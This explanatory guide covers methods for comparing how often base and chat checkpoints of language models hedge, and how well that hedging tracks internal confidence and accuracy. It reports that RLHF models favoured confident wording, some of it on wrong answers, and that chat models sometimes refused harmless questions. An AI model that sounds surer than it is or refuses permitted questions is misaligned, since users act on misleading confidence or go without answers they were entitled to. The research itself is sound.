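# How to compare expressed uncertainty in the base and chat versions of a language model

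## What is being compared, and why it is difficult

A large language model is a program that takes a text and computes, for every token in its vocabulary (a word or piece of a word), the probability that it comes next. Software picks one token, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. Expressed uncertainty is doubt shown in the answer's wording, through phrases such as "I think" or "possibly". The wording matters because most users have no other way to judge how far to trust an answer. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense (2026), in *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation*, point out that people tend to act on a wrong answer that sounds confident and to double-check a correct one that sounds hesitant.

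Many developers release a language model in two versions, a base checkpoint and a chat checkpoint. A checkpoint is a saved copy of a model's weights, the numbers used to compute its predictions. Developers save the base checkpoint after pretraining, the long first stage in which the model learns to continue text. They then train it further, a stage called post-training, to produce a chat checkpoint that answers users. *Chat Templates*, a page in a Hugging Face online course, explains the distinction using the base checkpoint SmolLM3-3B-Base and the chat checkpoint SmolLM3-3B.

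If the chat checkpoint hedges more or less often than the base checkpoint, post-training may not be the only cause. A researcher usually has to prompt the two checkpoints differently to get an answer from each, and the answers differ in other ways besides how often they hedge.

### From a base checkpoint to a chat checkpoint

*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides post-training into three methods. In supervised fine-tuning, developers train the model on example prompts with good responses, and it learns the question-and-answer format. In preference training, the model learns from comparisons between better and worse responses; Lambert connects this method mainly with style. In reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, the model attempts tasks that a program can check, such as mathematics problems, and training makes successful attempts more likely.

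Developers combine these methods in very different amounts. The openly documented Tülu 3 recipe uses about a million instruction examples, about a million preference pairs and then about 10,000 prompts with checkable answers. The recipe for DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, starts with more than 100,000 samples of worked reasoning and then uses large-scale reinforcement learning. Hedging habits could enter or disappear at any of these stages, so a result for one chat checkpoint may not hold for another with a different training history.

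Lambert shows the overall effect with a single prompt, "The president of the united states in 2006 was". Llama 3.1 405B Base, a base checkpoint from Meta, continued with George W. Bush, then went on to mention the governor of Florida, a deadline under an internet gambling law, John McCain and an amendment on plant breeders' rights. Tülu 3 405B, a chat checkpoint, returned two sentences giving Bush's name and the dates of his two terms. Both outputs contain the right name, but only the chat checkpoint's is recognisably a reply.

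### Why a bare question may bring more questions

A base checkpoint continues text, and in ordinary text a question is often followed by something other than its answer. Calvin University's teaching page *Training Pipeline* illustrates this with "What is the capital of France?". The continuations it lists include "Paris", a quiz-style set of four lettered cities, and a worksheet-style series of questions about the capitals of England, Belgium and Italy.

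OpenAI had this problem with GPT-3. Given a request to explain the moon landing to a six-year-old, the model might write more phrases of the same kind, Fortune (2022) reported. Jan Leike, who then led alignment research at OpenAI, explained in Axios' *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 guesses at a pattern as though the prompt were "text on a random webpage". To address this, OpenAI made InstructGPT, an early chat-style version of GPT-3, by fine-tuning GPT-3 on human labellers' demonstrations and their rankings of its outputs (*Aligning language models to follow instructions*, 2022).

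Framing the question with "Q:" and "A:" helps, but it does not mark where the answer should end. Course slides from the University of Washington (2026) show a model's output for "Q: What is 2+2? A:". The output begins with "Four", adds a remark about differentiating it, and moves on to a passage in Chinese about the speed of light.

Researchers therefore begin the prompt with example questions and answers (few-shot prompting). Lambert gives the usual number as three to eight or more. The examples make it likely that the next text will be an answer of the same length and form. They also give the base checkpoint a pattern for hedging. If every example answer is a bare name, the most likely continuation is another bare name, whatever probabilities the model assigns to the alternatives.

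Some base models need demonstrations more than others. Lambert notes in a lecture that base models are becoming more flexible through better data mixtures and midtraining, a stage towards the end of pretraining that uses higher-quality data. A recent base checkpoint may answer a question quite well without demonstrations. This simplifies experiments, but it also means that models called "base" can behave rather differently from one another.

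### The same question in two prompts

A chat checkpoint is designed to take input in a chat template, a fixed markup of user and assistant turns. Hugging Face's *Chat templates*, a reference page for its Transformers software library, explains that base and chat models both continue a sequence of tokens, and that a conversation is a sequence with extra tokens marking who is speaking. The last marker usually opens the assistant's turn, and without it the model may continue the user's message instead of replying. Markers differ between chat models, even those fine-tuned from the same base, and using the wrong ones can make performance drastically worse.

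The table below sets out how each checkpoint might receive one factual question. The outputs in the last row are illustrations.

| Part of the prompt | Base checkpoint | Chat checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Opening | A marker for the start of the text | The same kind of marker, sometimes followed by a system message with general instructions |
| Demonstrations | "Question: Who wrote *Middlemarch*? Answer: George Eliot. Question: In which year did the Berlin Wall fall? Answer: 1989." | Usually none |
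| The question itself | "Question: What is the capital of Australia?" | A marker that opens the user's turn, the words "What is the capital of Australia?", and a marker that closes the turn |
| Last item before the output | "Answer:" | A marker that opens the assistant's turn |
| Plausible output | "Canberra", and then a new question unless the software cuts it off | "The capital of Australia is Canberra." |

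Both prompts influence the style of the answer. The demonstrations on the left contain no hedges, and both of their answers are as short as possible. The markers on the right elicit the style the chat checkpoint learned in post-training. *MultiLoKo* (2025), a test of local knowledge in 31 languages, illustrates the practical difference. Its instructions asked for only a number, a place or something similar. Base models given five demonstrations followed this format much better than chat models, which sometimes wrote full sentences and sometimes refused harmless questions. Full sentences leave much more room for hedges such as "I believe" than one-word answers do.

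### Hedges, decisiveness and internal confidence

A hedge, called a "weakener" in some papers, is a phrase that weakens a claim, as in "I think it is Canberra". A strengthener is a phrase that marks a claim as certain, as in "I'm sure it is Canberra". A plain statement, such as "It is Canberra", has neither.

A simple count of hedges treats "very likely" and "this is only a guess" as the same thing. In *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?*, Yona, Aharoni and Geva (2024) instead score the decisiveness of each claim in a response from 0 to 1. The score is the probability that a reader would give to the claim being true, judging only by how the response words it. In their example, a response states flatly that Barack Obama is an American politician and then adds "I think he was born in 1961, but I'm not sure", which makes the second claim much less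 decisive than the first.

Internal confidence, which Yona and colleagues call intrinsic confidence, is a score from 0 to 1 for how strongly the model favours an answer. Researchers estimate it from the model's probabilities, from repeated samples or from activations, the intermediate numbers the model computes while producing its output. Suppose, for example, that a researcher asks a model the question about Australia 20 more times, and it answers "Canberra" 14 times and "Sydney" 6 times. Its internal confidence in "Canberra" is then 14/20, or 0.7. This definition does not require the model to feel doubt or be aware of it.

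### Faithfulness and calibration

Faithfulness is the match between decisiveness and internal confidence. For an answer with a single claim, Yona and colleagues compute it as

faithfulness = 1 − |decisiveness − internal confidence|

and for a longer response they average the gap over its claims. A plain "It is Canberra", with a decisiveness of 1.0 and an internal confidence of 0.7, scores 0.7. A hedged version that readers would put at 0.75 scores 0.95. Needless hedging costs as much as missing hedging, because only the size of the gap counts. To compare models they use an average that gives each level of internal confidence equal weight, which they call cMFG (conditional mean faithful generation).

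Unlike that formula, calibration depends on which answers are correct. A model is calibrated if a fraction p of the answers to which it assigns confidence p are correct. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense describe calibration as a property of a population of answers. In their example, a model that always has a confidence of 0.7 and is correct 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, although nobody can tell in advance which answers are right.

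A model can be faithful and still badly calibrated. Suppose it answers "The capital of Australia is Sydney", and all 20 repeated samples also give Sydney. Its internal confidence is 1, and its wording is plain, so its decisiveness is also close to 1. The answer is almost perfectly faithful, although it is false. Calibration needs more than one answer, so suppose the model answers 100 questions with the same internal confidence and plain wording, and gets 60 right. It is faithful on all 100 but badly calibrated, with a gap of 0.4 between confidence and accuracy. Yona, Geva and Matias (2026), in *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward*, call such confident errors "honest mistakes" and argue that only more knowledge can remove them, since the model has no internal doubt for a hedge to express.

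Conversely, wording can be calibrated without being faithful to the model's internal confidence. Suppose a model has an internal confidence of 1.0 in 50 answers, all correct, and 0.4 in another 50, of which 20 are correct. It puts "probably" in front of every answer, and readers take the word to mean 0.7. Since 70 of the 100 answers are correct, the wording is perfectly calibrated. But each answer has a faithfulness of only 0.7, and the hedges don't help readers decide which answers to check.

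Published comparisons of base and chat checkpoints have more often concerned calibration. Post-training often makes calibration worse, but not always. In *Selecting Open-Weight Language Models for Zero-Shot Intent Classification* (2026), the chat version was less calibrated than the base version in five of eight pairs of checkpoints and more calibrated in the other three. These results do not show whether faithfulness also fell, and they may not concern wording at all. The confidence measured may be the probability the model computes for its answer, or it may be verbalized confidence, which is a number or graded phrase the model gives when asked how sure it is. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that these two signals and hedging are not interchangeable, and that a model can do well on one and poorly on another.

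### What changes along with the hedges

Between a typical run on the base checkpoint and a typical run on the chat checkpoint, six things change:

- The weights change, because post-training adjusts them.
- The prompt format changes, from plain text to a chat template.
- The demonstrations change, since the base checkpoint usually needs some and the chat checkpoint usually receives none.
- The answers and their accuracy change, because the two checkpoints may name different cities and one may be right more often.
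- The internal confidence changes, even for questions to which both checkpoints give the same answer.
- The style in which hedges appear changes, perhaps from a "probably" inside a short phrase to a separate sentence about the limits of what the model can confirm.

Prompt format alone can change a model's answers. In *Programs-of-Layers in LLMs through the Lens of Cortical Areas* (2026), adding the chat template to otherwise identical mathematics prompts lowered accuracy on all six models. In *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses*, Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense (2026) found that accuracy on multiple-choice questions rose slightly with the template, while calibration got worse. The direction of the effect evidently depends on the models and the task, so there is no standard correction.

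Suppose a base checkpoint hedges in 5 answers out of 100 and its chat counterpart in 25. The weights, the format and the demonstrations all differ between the two, so any of them could have contributed to the difference of 20 percentage points. Post-training may account for all of it. Or the base checkpoint may have hedged rarely because its demonstrations contained no hedges, and with different demonstrations it might also have hedged in 25 answers. These influences can also cancel out. If post-training made a model blunter, and removing blunt demonstrations made it more cautious by the same amount, the raw difference would be zero and the effect of the training would go unnoticed.

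Even with identical prompts, two checkpoints can hedge at different rates because their internal confidence differs, not because they express it differently. Suppose both hedge whenever their internal confidence is below 0.7. If that happens on 40 of 100 questions for the base checkpoint and 15 for the chat checkpoint, their hedging rates are 40% and 15%. The chat checkpoint would look less cautious, although the relation between confidence and wording is the same in both.

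The researcher chooses the format and the demonstrations, and can match them or vary them one at a time. Accuracy, internal confidence and style depend partly on training, so the researcher can measure and adjust for them but cannot set them equal. Whether to adjust for them depends on the question. A researcher who only wants to know how often users of the chat checkpoint will see a hedge does not need to, but one who wants to know whether post-training changed how well hedges track internal confidence does.

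## Choosing the question and the pair of checkpoints

The question "Does post-training change hedging?" can mean at least four things, and each calls for comparing a different pair of arms. An arm is one combination of checkpoint, prompt format and demonstrations.

| Contrast | Base side | Chat side | What a difference shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| As used | Plain text with a few demonstrations | Chat template, no demonstrations | How the two behave in normal use |
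| Fixed prompt | Any prompt | Exactly the same prompt | What the change in weights does under that prompt |
| One stage | The checkpoint before the stage | The checkpoint after it, with the same prompt | What that stage of training does |
| Best prompt | The prompt that works best for the base checkpoint | The prompt that works best for the chat checkpoint | What each checkpoint can do |

The as-used contrast mixes the effects of the weights, the format and the demonstrations, which is acceptable when the question is practical, because users encounter all three together. The fixed-prompt contrast isolates the effect of the weights, but at least one checkpoint gets a prompt that does not suit it, and a different prompt might give a different result. A stage contrast is possible only if the developer has released the intermediate checkpoints.

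The best-prompt contrast measures ability and provides little evidence about habit. The researcher looks for the prompt under which each checkpoint's hedges best match its internal confidence, then compares the two checkpoints on new questions. Both need the same amount of searching, because trying 50 prompts on one and 3 on the other would give the first an advantage unrelated to training.

These contrasts can disagree without any of them being wrong. Suppose a chat checkpoint hedges in 25% of answers in its template, and the base checkpoint hedges in 5% with blunt demonstrations. Given the base checkpoint's prompt, the chat checkpoint hedges in 2%. The chat checkpoint then hedges more than the base checkpoint when each is used with its own prompt, but less when both get the base checkpoint's prompt.

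### Total and direct effects

Post-training can affect how often a model hedges in two ways. It can change how readily the model hedges on answers of a given quality, and it can change the quality of the answers. A model that gets more questions right may hedge less often just because fewer of its answers are doubtful. The total effect of post-training on hedging includes both, while the direct effect excludes any change in hedging that results from a change in accuracy.

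Suppose that both checkpoints receive the same prompt and the same 100 questions:

| | Right answers | Hedged among them | Wrong answers | Hedged among them | All hedged answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base checkpoint | 60 | 5% (3 answers) | 40 | 50% (20 answers) | 23 |
| Chat checkpoint | 80 | 10% (8 answers) | 20 | 60% (12 answers) | 20 |

The total effect is −3 percentage points, so post-training appears to have made the model slightly less cautious. But the chat checkpoint hedges more often on right answers and also more often on wrong ones. To find the direct effect, apply the chat checkpoint's hedging rates to the base checkpoint's mix of answers:

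0.10 × 60 + 0.60 × 40 = 30 hedged answers

That is 7 more than the base checkpoint's 23, so the direct effect is +7 points. The improvement in accuracy accounts for the remaining −10 points.

The size of the direct effect depends on which mix of answers the researcher holds fixed. With the chat checkpoint's mix, the base checkpoint's rates would give 0.05 × 80 + 0.50 × 20 = 14 hedged answers, so the direct effect is 20 − 14 = +6 points. Researchers who publish a direct effect should therefore state which mix they held fixed.

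Accuracy is a result of post-training here, unlike a nuisance such as an uneven choice of questions. A researcher who matches or adjusts for accuracy therefore removes part of what the training did, and can no longer report the result as a total effect. Estimating the direct effect also requires a stronger assumption, that nothing else affects both accuracy and hedging. An obscure topic could easily affect both, by making a model more likely to be wrong and more likely to imitate cautious writing.

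### A 2024 comparison of base and RLHF models

Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, compared base and post-trained models by the certainty of their wording. They first tested nine GPT, LLaMA-2 and Claude models that were in public use in 2023. Each model received 284 multiple-choice questions from MMLU, a test of knowledge in 57 subjects, under 49 prompts. All the prompts were zero-shot, meaning they contained no demonstrations, to imitate an ordinary user. Forty of them included an instruction to express certainty or uncertainty, such as "Please answer the question and provide your certainty level".

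Only about 5% of answers contained a marker of certainty or doubt under the standard MMLU prompt, compared with 65% when the prompt asked for one. Markers of certainty were more common than markers of doubt (20% of answers against 14%), and only 53% of the answers with markers of certainty were correct.

To find out where the preference for strengtheners came from, the researchers used the same prompting strategy on models from different points in training. They used davinci as the base GPT model, text-davinci-002 as the supervised fine-tuned model and text-davinci-003 as the RLHF model. RLHF (reinforcement learning from human feedback) is a form of preference training in which developers train a reward model to predict which of two responses people prefer, then train the language model to produce responses that score highly. The researchers also compared base LLaMA-2 models with versions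 trained with both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF.

The base models and text-davinci-002 produced more hedges than strengtheners. The RLHF models produced more strengtheners than hedges, and Zhou and colleagues concluded that RLHF had introduced this preference. But among the nine models in public use, the smallest LLaMA-2 chat model and Claude Instant, a lighter version of Claude, still used more hedges than strengtheners.

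They then looked for a cause in the reward by having an open reward model from the OpenAssistant project score responses to questions about capital cities. The responses were built on phrases such as "I think it's". Plain statements scored 4.03 on average, strengtheners 0.82 and hedges −1.86. Four of the datasets used to train that reward model showed a much weaker tendency in the same direction. Hedges appeared in 5.02% of the responses that annotators had rejected and 4.47% of those they had chosen. Strengtheners were also slightly more common in rejected responses (2.95% against 2.72%), so the annotators did not generally prefer confident language. In direct comparisons, the annotators preferred hedged text 9% less often than plain text.

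This evidence makes the explanation plausible, but OpenAssistant's reward model may differ from the ones that OpenAI and Meta used. Its scores also suggest that the reversal depends partly on the prompt. Plain statements received by far the highest reward, so RLHF with such a reward should mainly produce plain statements. When the prompt asks for a marker, a plain statement is a poor reply, and a strengthener scores higher than a hedge. The reversal may therefore reflect how these models respond to a request for certainty markers more than how often they hedge unasked.

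Because the zero-shot prompts contain no demonstrations, a base model may write something other than an answer, and a pattern search for hedges can still find a "maybe" in it. Base output may also contain more hedges than strengtheners because ordinary text does. In the preference datasets, hedged texts were about 1.7 times as common as texts with strengtheners. A base model trained on text with a similar balance could favour hedges however sure it was of the answer.

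### Whether the three GPT models share a pretrained model

A clean comparison needs checkpoints that descend from the same pretrained model. OpenAI's documentation shows that davinci does not share a pretrained model with text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003. OpenAI's index of models for researchers, quoted by a Microsoft moderator in reply to Machida's question *Is text-davinci-003 GPT 3.0 and different from ChatGPT, GPT-3.5?* (2023), describes text-davinci-002 as based on code-davinci-002, a base model good for completing code, and text-davinci-003 as an improvement on text-davinci-002. These three models belong to the GPT-3.5 series, which OpenAI trained on a blend of text and code. *A Comprehensive Capability Analysis of GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 Series Models* (2023) gives the same ancestry and places davinci at the start of the older GPT-3 series.

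The step from davinci to text-davinci-002 therefore changes the pretrained model as well as adding fine-tuning. If hedging had changed at that step, we could not have told which of the two was responsible. The reversal came later, between text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, which share a pretrained model. The mismatch in pretrained models weakens the claim about the base model more than the claim about RLHF.

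Even the later step does not perfectly isolate the effect of RLHF. The phrase "an improvement on" does not rule out other changes, such as new data. According to OpenAI's index, text-davinci-002 was itself trained by supervised fine-tuning on human demonstrations and on model outputs that labellers had given the top score, so some human preferences about wording could have entered before RLHF began.

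The LLaMA-2 comparison has a different weakness. Meta made each chat model from the corresponding base model, but used both supervised fine-tuning and RLHF. The comparison can therefore support a claim about post-training as a whole, but it can't show which stage mattered. The agreement between the two families strengthens the case that RLHF is responsible, although neither family isolates its effect within a fully matched series.

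In hindsight, code-davinci-002 would have been the right base model for the GPT series. Researchers can no longer correct the comparison because OpenAI withdrew davinci, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 from its service in January 2024.

### What staged open releases add

Some developers now publish the model after each stage of post-training. For OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, both from the Allen Institute for AI, researchers can download the base checkpoint and the checkpoints after supervised fine-tuning (SFT), direct preference optimization (DPO) and the final stage, reinforcement learning (RL). DPO trains the model on pairs of better and worse responses without a separate reward model. The base checkpoint for Tülu 3 8B is Meta's Llama 3.1 8B.

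Parikh (2026), in *This Is a Good Paper, Right?*, used such checkpoints to study how the certainty of a user's wording affects a model's agreement. The study presents 20 personal decisions, such as what to name a cat, and varies the end of the question, as in "Luna is the better choice, right?" and "Luna is the better choice, maybe?". The confidence gap is the rate of agreement after "maybe?" minus the rate after "right?". It measures how a model responds to the user's uncertainty. The model must answer yes or no, so it cannot hedge, but the design is still a useful guide for a study of hedging.

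The table gives the confidence gap in percentage points. The figures in brackets are the shares of yes-or-no replies on the study's other prompts.

| Pipeline | Base | SFT | DPO | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B | −3 (82%) | +7 (98%) | +18 (85%) | +13 (94%) |
| OLMo 3 7B | +5 (92%) | +10 (100%) | +7 (99%) | +10 (100%) |
| Tülu 3 8B | −4 (51%) | +13 (90%) | +30 (95%) | +22 (99%) |
| Nemotron 3.5 Lightning | 0 (73%) | not tested | not tested | +28 (96%) |

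None of the base checkpoints has a gap distinguishable from zero, but all four final checkpoints do. Parikh concludes that post-training creates the gap in these pipelines. The evidence is strong for Tülu 3 and Nemotron but weaker for OLMo 3 7B, because the 95% interval for its base checkpoint runs from −2 to +12, which includes the final value of +10.

According to the study's appendix, the base checkpoints got the question as plain text followed by "Answer:", with no demonstrations. The later OLMo checkpoints got it as a user's turn with no system prompt, and the later Tülu and Nemotron checkpoints got it in the chat template supplied with the model. The step from base to SFT therefore changes both the prompt format and the weights. The steps after SFT change only the weights, so they are easier to interpret. For Tülu 3, the gap grows from +13 (95% interval +7 to +19) at SFT to +30 (+22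 to +38) at DPO. The intervals do not overlap, which is good evidence that the DPO stage affects the gap under this prompt.

The share of replies that answer the question also matters. Only about half of the Tülu 3 base checkpoint's replies were a yes or a no, and the study counts any other reply as a failure to agree, which shrinks the measured gap. If half of the replies are unusable in both conditions, a gap of 20 points among the usable ones appears as a gap of 10. Dividing by the answer rate corrects for this but changes little here, since −4 divided by 0.51 is about −8, still far from +22. In a study of hedging, an answer rate of 51% could do more harm, because the unanswered questions may be the ones where the model would have hedged.

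Staged checkpoints can also show whether internal confidence changes at the same stage as the wording. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) reports that in Tülu 3 and Zephyr (a model built on Mistral 7B), the probabilities for the first token of the answer became more concentrated from one stage to the next. If hedging falls over the same stages, the cause could be a change in how readily the model expresses doubt or a drop in the doubt itself. Different kinds of post-training also affect confidence differently. *Post-Training Shifts Confidence* (2026) found that after RL, a model's confidence in its finished chains of reasoning was a good guide to which ones to trust. After on-policy distillation, in which a model learns from a teacher's judgement of the model's own outputs, filtering by confidence made the results worse.

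### When the base checkpoint has already seen instructions

The stage contrast assumes that a base checkpoint has not yet had the kind of training under study. For recent models this is often only partly true, because developers add question-and-answer data during midtraining and usually release the checkpoint from the end of midtraining as "base".

This is easy to see in OLMo because its developers publish the composition of their data. OLMo 2's midtraining data included 17 billion tokens of FLAN, a large set of tasks written as instructions with answers (*OLMo-Detect*, 2026). *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a midtraining mix of 100 billion tokens for the next generation. FLAN makes up 5.0% of that mix, supervised fine-tuning data from Tülu 3 makes up 1.1%, and five sets of synthetic reasoning data, several of them collected from other companies' models, make up about 6.5%.

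About 1.1 billion tokens of the mix, or 1.1%, are text written to train an assistant. If those responses contain few hedges, or hedges of a standard kind, the base checkpoint may already write the same way. A comparison of OLMo 3's base and SFT checkpoints would then underestimate the effect of training on assistant-style data, because both were trained on some of it. Instruction data may also widen the gap between different base checkpoints. In Parikh's study, the OLMo base checkpoints answered 82% and 92% of the time, against 51% for Llama 3.1 8B, though these models differ in many other ways.

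A report should therefore state what kind of base checkpoint it used and whether the developer has documented the training data. If the developer also released a checkpoint from before midtraining, it is worth including as an additional arm. That checkpoint will probably need more help from demonstrations, but including it shows how much of the difference appeared before post-training officially started. If the data are undisclosed, it is safe to draw conclusions only about the effect of the training between the two released checkpoints.

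### Whose uncertainty a base checkpoint expresses

When a chat checkpoint writes "I think it is Canberra", readers take the "I" to be the model. It is much less obvious that the "I" is the model when a base checkpoint writes the same sentence. A base checkpoint is trained to predict text that people wrote, and people hedge for their own reasons. If the prompt is the opening of a forum post by an anxious student, "I think" may be the most likely continuation even if the model assigns a probability of 0.99 to Canberra. A plain statement may be the most likely continuation of an encyclopaedia article, even if the model is unsure of the city.

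On this view, a hedge in base output is a prediction about an author. Some evidence for this comes from a study, described in the survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), in which researchers inserted phrases such as "I'm sure" and "I think" into prompts. Accuracy varied greatly with the phrase, and expressions of high certainty lowered it. According to the survey, the results suggest that models' confidence scores imitate the language of the training set rather than reflect real uncertainty.

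The opposing view is that a model could predict hedges well by using its own uncertainty as a clue, because writers tend to hedge where facts are obscure or disputed, and a model's own probabilities are often spread out in the same places. *Self-Aware Knowledge Probing* (2026) offers some support. When researchers added "possibly" to factual statements, the calibration of Gemma 3 models improved, both base and instruction-tuned, so the word evidently has some systematic connection with the probabilities that a base model computes. But the researchers chose where to put the word, so the result does not show that the model would hedge in the right places by itself.

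*LLMs Should Express Uncertainty Explicitly* (2026) goes further and argues that the signal for confidence "already exists in the pretrained model". In its experiments, a model that had usually been highly confident when wrong learned to give low confidence to most of its wrong answers. An analysis of the model's activations suggested that training had mainly improved the late step that turns an existing signal into a stated number. The finding concerns numbers, not hedges, and a model can contain information about its own reliability long before its wording reflects it.

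The most useful questions are those where human uncertainty and model uncertainty differ. Many people would hedge about the capital of Kazakhstan, but a large model may be almost certain of it. Other questions, such as the name of a small town's main street, are easy for the people who usually write about them but hard for the model. If hedges track the model's own uncertainty, they should appear for the street but not the capital, and if they only predict what an author would write, the pattern should be reversed. Researchers can also keep the question the same and change the implied author. If the hedging rate changes a great deal while the model's internal confidence stays the same, the implied author explains most of the hedging.

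The two views allow different conclusions from the same data. Suppose hedges match internal confidence fairly well in the base checkpoint and poorly in the chat checkpoint. If base hedges express the model's own uncertainty, post-training has damaged the link between hedges and confidence, and it makes sense to look for ways to preserve that link. If base hedges only predict how human authors would hedge, the base checkpoint may score well because people and the model find some of the same things difficult. In that case, the researcher can report that the match got worse, but not that the model used to be more candid about its doubts.

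Chat checkpoints also have this problem to some extent, since one can describe them as predicting an assistant's words. But post-training gives that assistant a fairly stable identity, whereas the author implied by a base prompt changes with the demonstrations. The evidence so far supports the claim that information about confidence exists before post-training. It does not yet show that unprompted hedges in base output express that information, so "the base checkpoint's hedges matched its internal confidence" is safer wording than "the base checkpoint admitted its uncertainty".

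## Getting a base model to answer without teaching it how much to hedge

The demonstrations that get a base model to answer also show it how much to hedge, so a researcher who counts the hedges in its answers is partly measuring the effect of the prompt.

Any prompt that gets a base model to answer also gives it some cue about how certain to sound, but the researcher can find out how much of the measured hedging came from the prompt.

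### How strongly demonstrations set the style

Good evidence comes from attempts to turn base models into assistants by prompting alone. *The Unlocking Spell on Base LLMs* (Lin, Ravichander and colleagues, 2023) introduced URIAL, a prompt with general instructions and three example questions with answers in the style of ChatGPT. The example answers open by engaging with the question, list points in detail and close with a friendly summary. One offers sympathy, advice and ethical caveats in response to a question about torturing a friend.

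On the base model Llama 2 7B, answers averaged 87 words with plain demonstrations and 200 with URIAL. The safety score, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 1.97 with plain demonstrations and 4.29 with URIAL. It rose to 4.97 when the researchers added five more examples, one of them about safety. A handful of examples changed both the length of the answers and their caution. Lin and colleagues did not measure hedging, but hedges are probably no harder to copy than disclaimers.

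They also compared base and chat checkpoints token by token, by checking how the base checkpoint ranked each token in a response from the chat checkpoint. With Llama 2 7B, the base checkpoint ranked 77.7% of the tokens first and 92.2% in its top three. The tokens outside the top three were mostly stylistic, such as "However" and "Remember". Post-training and demonstrations therefore have much of their effect on the same kind of word, which makes their effects especially hard to separate in a study of hedging.

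*Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?* (Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2024) tests which part of a demonstration matters, using MT-Bench, which scores responses to instructions from 1 to 10. Llama 3.1 8B scored 6.25 without demonstrations and 6.95 with the three from URIAL. It scored 6.83 with only the example answers and 4.48 with only the questions. When the answers came from a different category of task, so that both their style and content were wrong, it scored 3.73. Most of the benefit comes from the example answers, so their wording needs the most care.

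Some later prompts work even better. *RIDE* (2025) describes a method that selects and restyles demonstrations according to the features that make them effective. With these demonstrations, the base checkpoint of Mistral 7B outscored the chat version on three datasets. Prompting was less successful in the Basque experiments of *In-context Learning vs. Instruction Tuning* (2025), where a base model scored 2.98 without demonstrations and 3.99 with URIAL, while the instruction-tuned version scored 4.57. For a study of hedging, this kind of success is a drawback, because the better a prompt imitates an assistant, the less the output shows about how the base checkpoint writes without examples to copy.

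### Plain demonstrations and a fixed share of hedges

Plain demonstrations, such as "Answer: George Eliot", can make a base model look more confident than it would under another prompt. *Revisiting Epistemic Markers in Confidence Estimation* (2025) excluded base models after finding that the ones it tried produced far fewer markers of certainty or doubt than instruction-tuned models did on the same datasets. The difference may be real, but results from a single style of prompt cannot show whether it would persist under another.

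If the researcher puts hedges in some of the demonstrations, the base model's hedging rate tends towards the share they chose. *Calibrate Before Use* (2021) identified two biases in GPT-3: majority label bias, where the model tends to give the most common answer among the demonstrations, and recency bias, where it tends to repeat an answer from near the end of the prompt. If hedges behave like labels, both the number of hedged demonstrations and their position will affect how often the model hedges.

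Hedging half of the example answers in a prompt is no more neutral than hedging none of them. The model has no majority to copy, but the examples still suggest a kind of text in which half the answers are hedged.

Researchers can also ask for hedges directly. The main experiments in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) used a system prompt that instructed models to convey their uncertainty by "precisely hedging your answer", with at most one marker per sentence. This is a sensible way to collect enough hedges to study. It is less suitable for comparing base and chat checkpoints, because the instruction itself elicits the hedging being compared, and the chat checkpoint has had much more training in following instructions.

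### Hedges that match the model's own confidence

A more careful approach is to hedge only the demonstrations about which the model is actually uncertain. Yona and colleagues did this in a prompt they called "Uncertainty+". They prepared it separately for each model, as follows:

1. They had the model answer questions from TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, and estimated its internal confidence in each answer from 20 further samples.
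2. They randomly chose 10 answers with a confidence of 1.0 and 10 with a lower confidence.
3. They left the first 10 plain and rewrote the others by hand, adding a hedge that brought the decisiveness close to the model's confidence.
4. For each prompt, they drew m = 2 plain and m = 2 hedged examples from this pool and added an instruction to hedge when uncertain.
5. They repeated the draw r = 3 times and averaged the results.

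The repeated draws reduce the influence of any one example, and the researchers found that three draws were enough for consistent results. But they tested only instruction-tuned models, and the method causes two problems when one of the checkpoints is a base model.

The first problem is that the two checkpoints get different demonstrations. The base checkpoint may be unsure about a question that the chat checkpoint answers with complete confidence, so the two prompts would contain different questions and different hedges. A researcher can use one set of demonstrations for both checkpoints by choosing some questions on which both have a confidence of 1.0 and others on which both have a similar, lower confidence.

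The second difficulty, which is harder to avoid, is that the prompt teaches the relation between confidence and wording that the researcher wants to measure. If a base checkpoint hedges in the right places after seeing such examples, it may have had that habit already or learned it from the prompt. "Uncertainty+" therefore suits the best-prompt contrast, but not a claim about habit. It also fixes the hedged share at 50%.

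How much a model can learn from such a prompt seems to depend on the prompt's length and on the form in which the model expresses confidence. In *Teaching Models to Express Their Uncertainty in Words* (2022), GPT-3 gave a probability for its answers to arithmetic questions after seeing between 1 and 50 random demonstrations. It was visibly uncalibrated with few demonstrations and began to improve at 25. With 50, its calibration was close to that of models fine-tuned on more than 2,500 examples.

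Hedges were harder to teach in *Navigating the Grey Area* (Zhou, Jurafsky and Hashimoto, 2023), which gave GPT-3 about 50 demonstrations, with a hedge wherever the model's probability for the correct answer was below 0.5. The model then got 74% of its hedged answers right and 83% of its unhedged ones, a small difference in the intended direction. When the demonstrations instead used strengtheners for high probabilities, accuracy was about 79% with or without one. Unlike the rule in "Uncertainty+", the hedging rule calls for a hedge even when the model is sure of a wrong answer, because its probability for the correct answer is then low. The model's own confidence does not justify that hedge, so such a prompt teaches calibration more than faithfulness.

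### Document frames

A document frame is the opening of a document in which an answer would naturally come next, such as an interview with an expert or a forum page with a question and the start of a reply. It contains no example answers, so the checkpoint has no hedges to copy. But it does imply an author, which affects hedging as described earlier.

On forum pages, hedging differs between questions and answers. Zhou and colleagues counted a set of phrases in the Stack Exchange section of The Pile, a large pretraining dataset. Hedges appeared 436 times per million words in answers and 222 times in questions, while strengtheners appeared 104 times in answers and 280 times in questions. Much of this language has little to do with how sure the writer is. People asking questions wrote "I'm sure it's a simple error", and people answering them wrote "I think this should work for you" to be polite.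 A base checkpoint that continues a forum reply may reproduce these polite hedges.

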